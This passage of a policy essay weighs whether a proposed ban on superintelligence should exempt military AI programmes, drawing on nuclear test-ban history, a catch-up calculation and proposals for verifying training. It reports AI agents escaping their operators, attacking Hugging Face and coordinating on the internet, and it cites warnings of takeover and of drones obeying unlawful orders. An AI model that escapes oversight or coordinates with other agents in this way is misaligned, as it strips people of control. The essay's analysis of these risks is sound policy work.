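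Those words may not be enough to bind the Pentagon. American courts presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government unless Congress indicates otherwise. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service*, a 2019 patent case, the Supreme Court relied on that presumption to hold that a federal agency was not a "person". "Entity" is a broader word, but the penalties in the summary suit private offenders. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, and an entity would face the "corporate death penalty", which is hard to apply to a government body such as the Navy.

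Sanders and Casar compare the bill's penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. This is a problem for anyone who wants the ban to cover the Pentagon, because the Atomic Energy Act forbids private bomb-making but authorises the government's own weapons programme. Unless the bill's definitions name federal agencies, a court could well conclude that Congress meant to ban private development of superintelligence but allow the government's own.

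When *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) was published, the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, could still veto it.

### Why AI is harder to divide than a bomb test

Negotiators in 1963 could separate permitted nuclear tests from banned ones by where they took place. Separating civilian from military AI would be much harder, because the same models are used for both. Most of the companies that a pause would stop have already sold models to the Pentagon, and any of them could describe its next training run as a defence project.

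Another difficulty is that a frontier model is a file of numbers, called weights, which are very expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. A defence programme could take a company's best model on the day a pause began, keep improving it, and return the improved version to the company when the pause ended. A spy could also copy it, so an exemption that kept one country's military ahead might end up supplying its rival with the same model.

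Chips and staff can also move easily from one use to another. In 1959 the American nuclear test organisation fell apart within months because it had no work besides testing. A data centre could do other work during a pause, such as answering customers' questions, and its operators could quickly switch it back to training. If researchers moved to an exempt programme with their equipment, the pause would displace work into defence, an effect that is hard to find in the history of biological research.

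The biggest difference from nuclear testing is the risk of losing control. Moving nuclear tests underground contained the fallout, but a model that escapes its operators is dangerous whoever owns it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face in July, but more capable, might take over much of the internet. That could happen whether the agents started out in a company's test system or the Air Force's.

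Military laboratories often keep their networks separate from the internet and have long experience of guarding secrets, but they might be no quicker than a company to notice an accident. According to Sen. Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than a thousand of its agents had got onto the internet and were coordinating with each other.

A government could also misuse a monopoly on the most advanced models. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warned that a fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse. He wanted autonomous weapons to be subject to courts, legislation and senior human officers. The danger of misuse would grow if a pause froze the models available to companies, courts, journalists and opposition parties while the executive's models kept improving. The underground tests allowed under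 the 1963 test ban did not risk helping a president overrule Congress.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a pause stops all frontier training except in one defence programme, with a tenth of the computing power used for the last unrestricted training run. At first the programme can train only a weaker model. But training methods improve, so the same result takes less computing power each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates this improvement at about sixfold a year.

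The programme matches the last unrestricted run after *t* years, when:

0.1 × 6^t = 1, so t = log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years, or about 15 months

The result depends heavily on both numbers. The table shows the months needed to catch up.

| Yearly improvement in methods | A quarter of frontier computing | A tenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 24 | 40 | 80 |
| Threefold | 15 | 25 | 50 |
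| Sixfold | 9 | 15 | 31 |
| Tenfold | 7 | 12 | 24 |

Progress would probably slow during a real pause. Much of the sixfold annual progress comes from thousands of researchers running experiments on enormous numbers of chips, and most of that work would have stopped. If progress fell to threefold a year, the programme would need about 25 months. The tenfold row covers the possibility that progress speeds up instead because AI systems inside the programme do much of the research.

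A programme that kept adding computing power would catch up sooner. If methods improved only threefold a year but the programme doubled its computing power every year, the combined gain would again be sixfold and the wait 15 months. The formula also assumes the programme has to train its model from scratch. If it received a copy of the best existing weights, it would match the frontier on the first day and could use its tenth of the computing power to go further.

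These figures are rough, because a technique that saves computing power in a small model sometimes fails in a large one, and a single yearly average hides big differences between tasks. Still, under the original assumptions, a five-year pause with a defence exemption would hold back the most capable model in the world for 15 months, and for nearly four years after that, the most capable model would be secret.

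A pause with this exemption would still have some value. With no pause at all, the companies would have used the same improvements with ten times the computing power, so the exempt programme would always be at least 15 months behind where they would have been. There would also be only one or a few such programmes instead of a whole industry. Safety researchers might make good use of the 15 months, but they could study only the older models unless the programme gave them access to its own.

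### The case for letting defence out

The best argument for an exemption is that countries may not accept a stricter deal. Neither the United States nor China endorsed even voluntary principles on military AI in February 2026, and Trump has since told American security agencies to adopt advanced models quickly. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, rejects a halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". American and Chinese generals could likewise argue that the other country must not build it first.

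A civilian limit could still do some good. Companies own most of the computing power used for frontier AI, so a rule that bound only them would cover the largest training runs, at least until that work moved beyond the rule's reach. Governments would also gain practice in inspecting companies' training runs and recognising dangerous ones. Anthropic has already begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access. Some of these inspection methods might later be useful at military sites. Inspection of civilian nuclear plants similarly developed while nuclear weapons factories stayed closed to inspectors.

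This is a forecast, though, and it lacks the kind of negotiating record that supports the exemption in the 1963 test ban. No draft pause has reached negotiations, so no government is publicly known to have rejected one because it covered defence. Trump has also resisted oversight of AI companies, so exempting the military might not be enough to persuade the United States to join.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that a slowdown need not let China win, because the United States has other ways to slow China, chiefly export controls, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. If that is right, it also weakens the case for a defence exemption, since a country that can slow its companies for safety without losing to China can probably do the same with a military programme that uses the same models.

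### Assuming the worst about the other side

The main reply is that each government would have to guess what the other was doing under its exemption, and would have good reason to guess high. Suppose American analysts think China has kept between a tenth and two fifths of its frontier computing power for exempt work. At sixfold progress, a programme with a tenth would need 15 months to match its country's last unrestricted model, and one with two fifths would need 6. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so the nine-month uncertainty is about as large as the lead.

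A cautious American planner would prepare for the faster case by expanding the exempt programme. Chinese planners would see or suspect the expansion and do the same. Both governments could do this while complying fully with the civilian pause. Soviet weapons scientists assumed that Nixon had only hidden his germ weapons programme, even though he had closed it. If AI programmes were openly exempt, there would be much less doubt that the work was continuing.

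Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, but accounts of what they agreed differ. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) noted that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

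Two years earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included that in their published accounts. The Shenzhen agreement, if there was one, would be broader but much less certain. It would restrict only how armed forces use AI, so either country could train a model of any size for its military and still keep a human in every decision.

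The talks are nonetheless a little encouraging for people who want a pause to cover defence. If Bessent's account is accurate, both leaders were willing to discuss military AI, which most AI rules leave out. They can continue that discussion in the regular AI dialogue with China that Washington announced after an earlier summit in September. Amodei also welcomed a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could be useful if it covered accidents at military laboratories, but neither government is known to have promised that.

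### Checking a military data centre

Researchers have suggested several ways to verify limits on AI training. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would collect a sample of chips, read the snapshots and check that each one came from a training run the owner had declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. According to the paper, some of the technology still has to be built or properly tested.

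These methods work only if inspectors know roughly where the chips are, and an exemption for military sites would make even civilian inspections less reliable. If 20,000 chips disappeared from a company's records, the government could say that the army had bought them. Inspectors could not check this, so the government could explain any missing chips the same way. A workable agreement would need at least a count of the chips at exempt sites, even if inspectors never learned what the chips were used for.

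Inspectors could check such a count from outside by measuring electricity use. The widely used H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so a military data centre that never drew more than 10 megawatts could run at most about 7,000 of them. A sealed meter at the fence would reveal little about the work inside. Inspectors would also need to know which type of chip was in use, because newer chips do more with the same power. A determined cheat might also hide a generator.

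This comes close to satisfying Coe and Vaynman's two conditions for arms control, since it could expose a large secret training run without exposing a war plan. Snapshots of the models would reveal far more. A defence ministry might fear that the snapshots contained classified data, or that a foreign device attached to its chips could sabotage the chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets during inspections through managed access, but measures such as covering screens and locking rooms would not help much when the secret is the model's weights.

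Governments could begin preparing before they agree on any limit. IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare verification measures. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* instead calls for a UN process on verification, with methods that can work "during periods of rivalry and low trust". The two-country approach seems more likely to extend verification to military sites, because few governments have frontier programmes to inspect and the two that matter most are already talking. A UN process would have more legitimacy with other countries, which would also suffer if an exempt model escaped control.

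### Narrower exemptions

If a government insists on a defence exemption, the most promising compromise is to exempt its armed forces' use of AI models but not their training of them. Armed forces could use any model that existed when the pause began, for any lawful purpose and in complete secrecy, but nobody could train a stronger one. Most of the secrets a military wants to protect concern how it uses a model, while the danger of losing control of AI comes mainly from training more capable models.

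The difficulty is that agencies want to adapt commercial models to their own data. This is a kind of training, and enough of it can make a model more capable, so an agreement would need to limit the computing power used for adaptation. Negotiators would probably argue over that limit for as long as they argued over pounds of nuclear yield in the 1990s.

If military AI training continues, the same safety tests could apply inside classified programmes. Testing whether a model can build a biological weapon or escape its operators need not reveal what the model is for. Some members of Congress have proposed rules for defence AI, but these rules focus on how AI is used and leave much to the defence secretary's discretion. Under Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *SAM AI Bill* (2026), the secretary would decide which uses count as "high-consequence", a category that includes targeting, cyber operations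 and nuclear command.

Senator Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act has a waiver for autonomous lethal force. The secretary must sign the waiver in writing and cannot delegate the decision. Congress would get an unclassified notice within five days, but the important details could be in a classified annex, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). Even without a waiver, the bill would not stop the Pentagon from training a model of any size.

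Tests are more convincing when the tester doesn't work for the programme. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who work inside a bank but report to the regulator. Evaluators with security clearances could do the same job in a classified laboratory, if they reported to an agency outside the Pentagon that could stop a training run. That would reassure Congress more than Beijing, which has no reason to trust inspectors Washington has cleared. China would want its own people or instruments there, and the United States would want the same in China.

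A cap on exempt computing power is easier to verify than any rule about purpose. In the calculation, cutting the programme from a tenth to a hundredth of frontier computing doubles the catch-up time to 31 months. But a fixed computing cap becomes looser as methods improve, unlike the one-tonne limit on nerve agents. If methods improve sixfold a year, negotiators would have to halve the cap about every four and a half months to hold an exempt programme at the same level of capability. Few defence ministries would agree to that in advance. A capability threshold avoids this problem, but only if independent testers can examine the models.

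An expiry date would force the government to justify the exemption again, adding some of the burden that Rosendorff and Milner thought an escape clause needs. The date would have to come early, because a programme with a tenth of frontier computing could catch up in 15 months, and a review after two years would be too late. A six-month exemption, renewable only by a public vote in Congress, would let legislators stop the programme while it was still well behind, provided it had not started with a copy of the best model.
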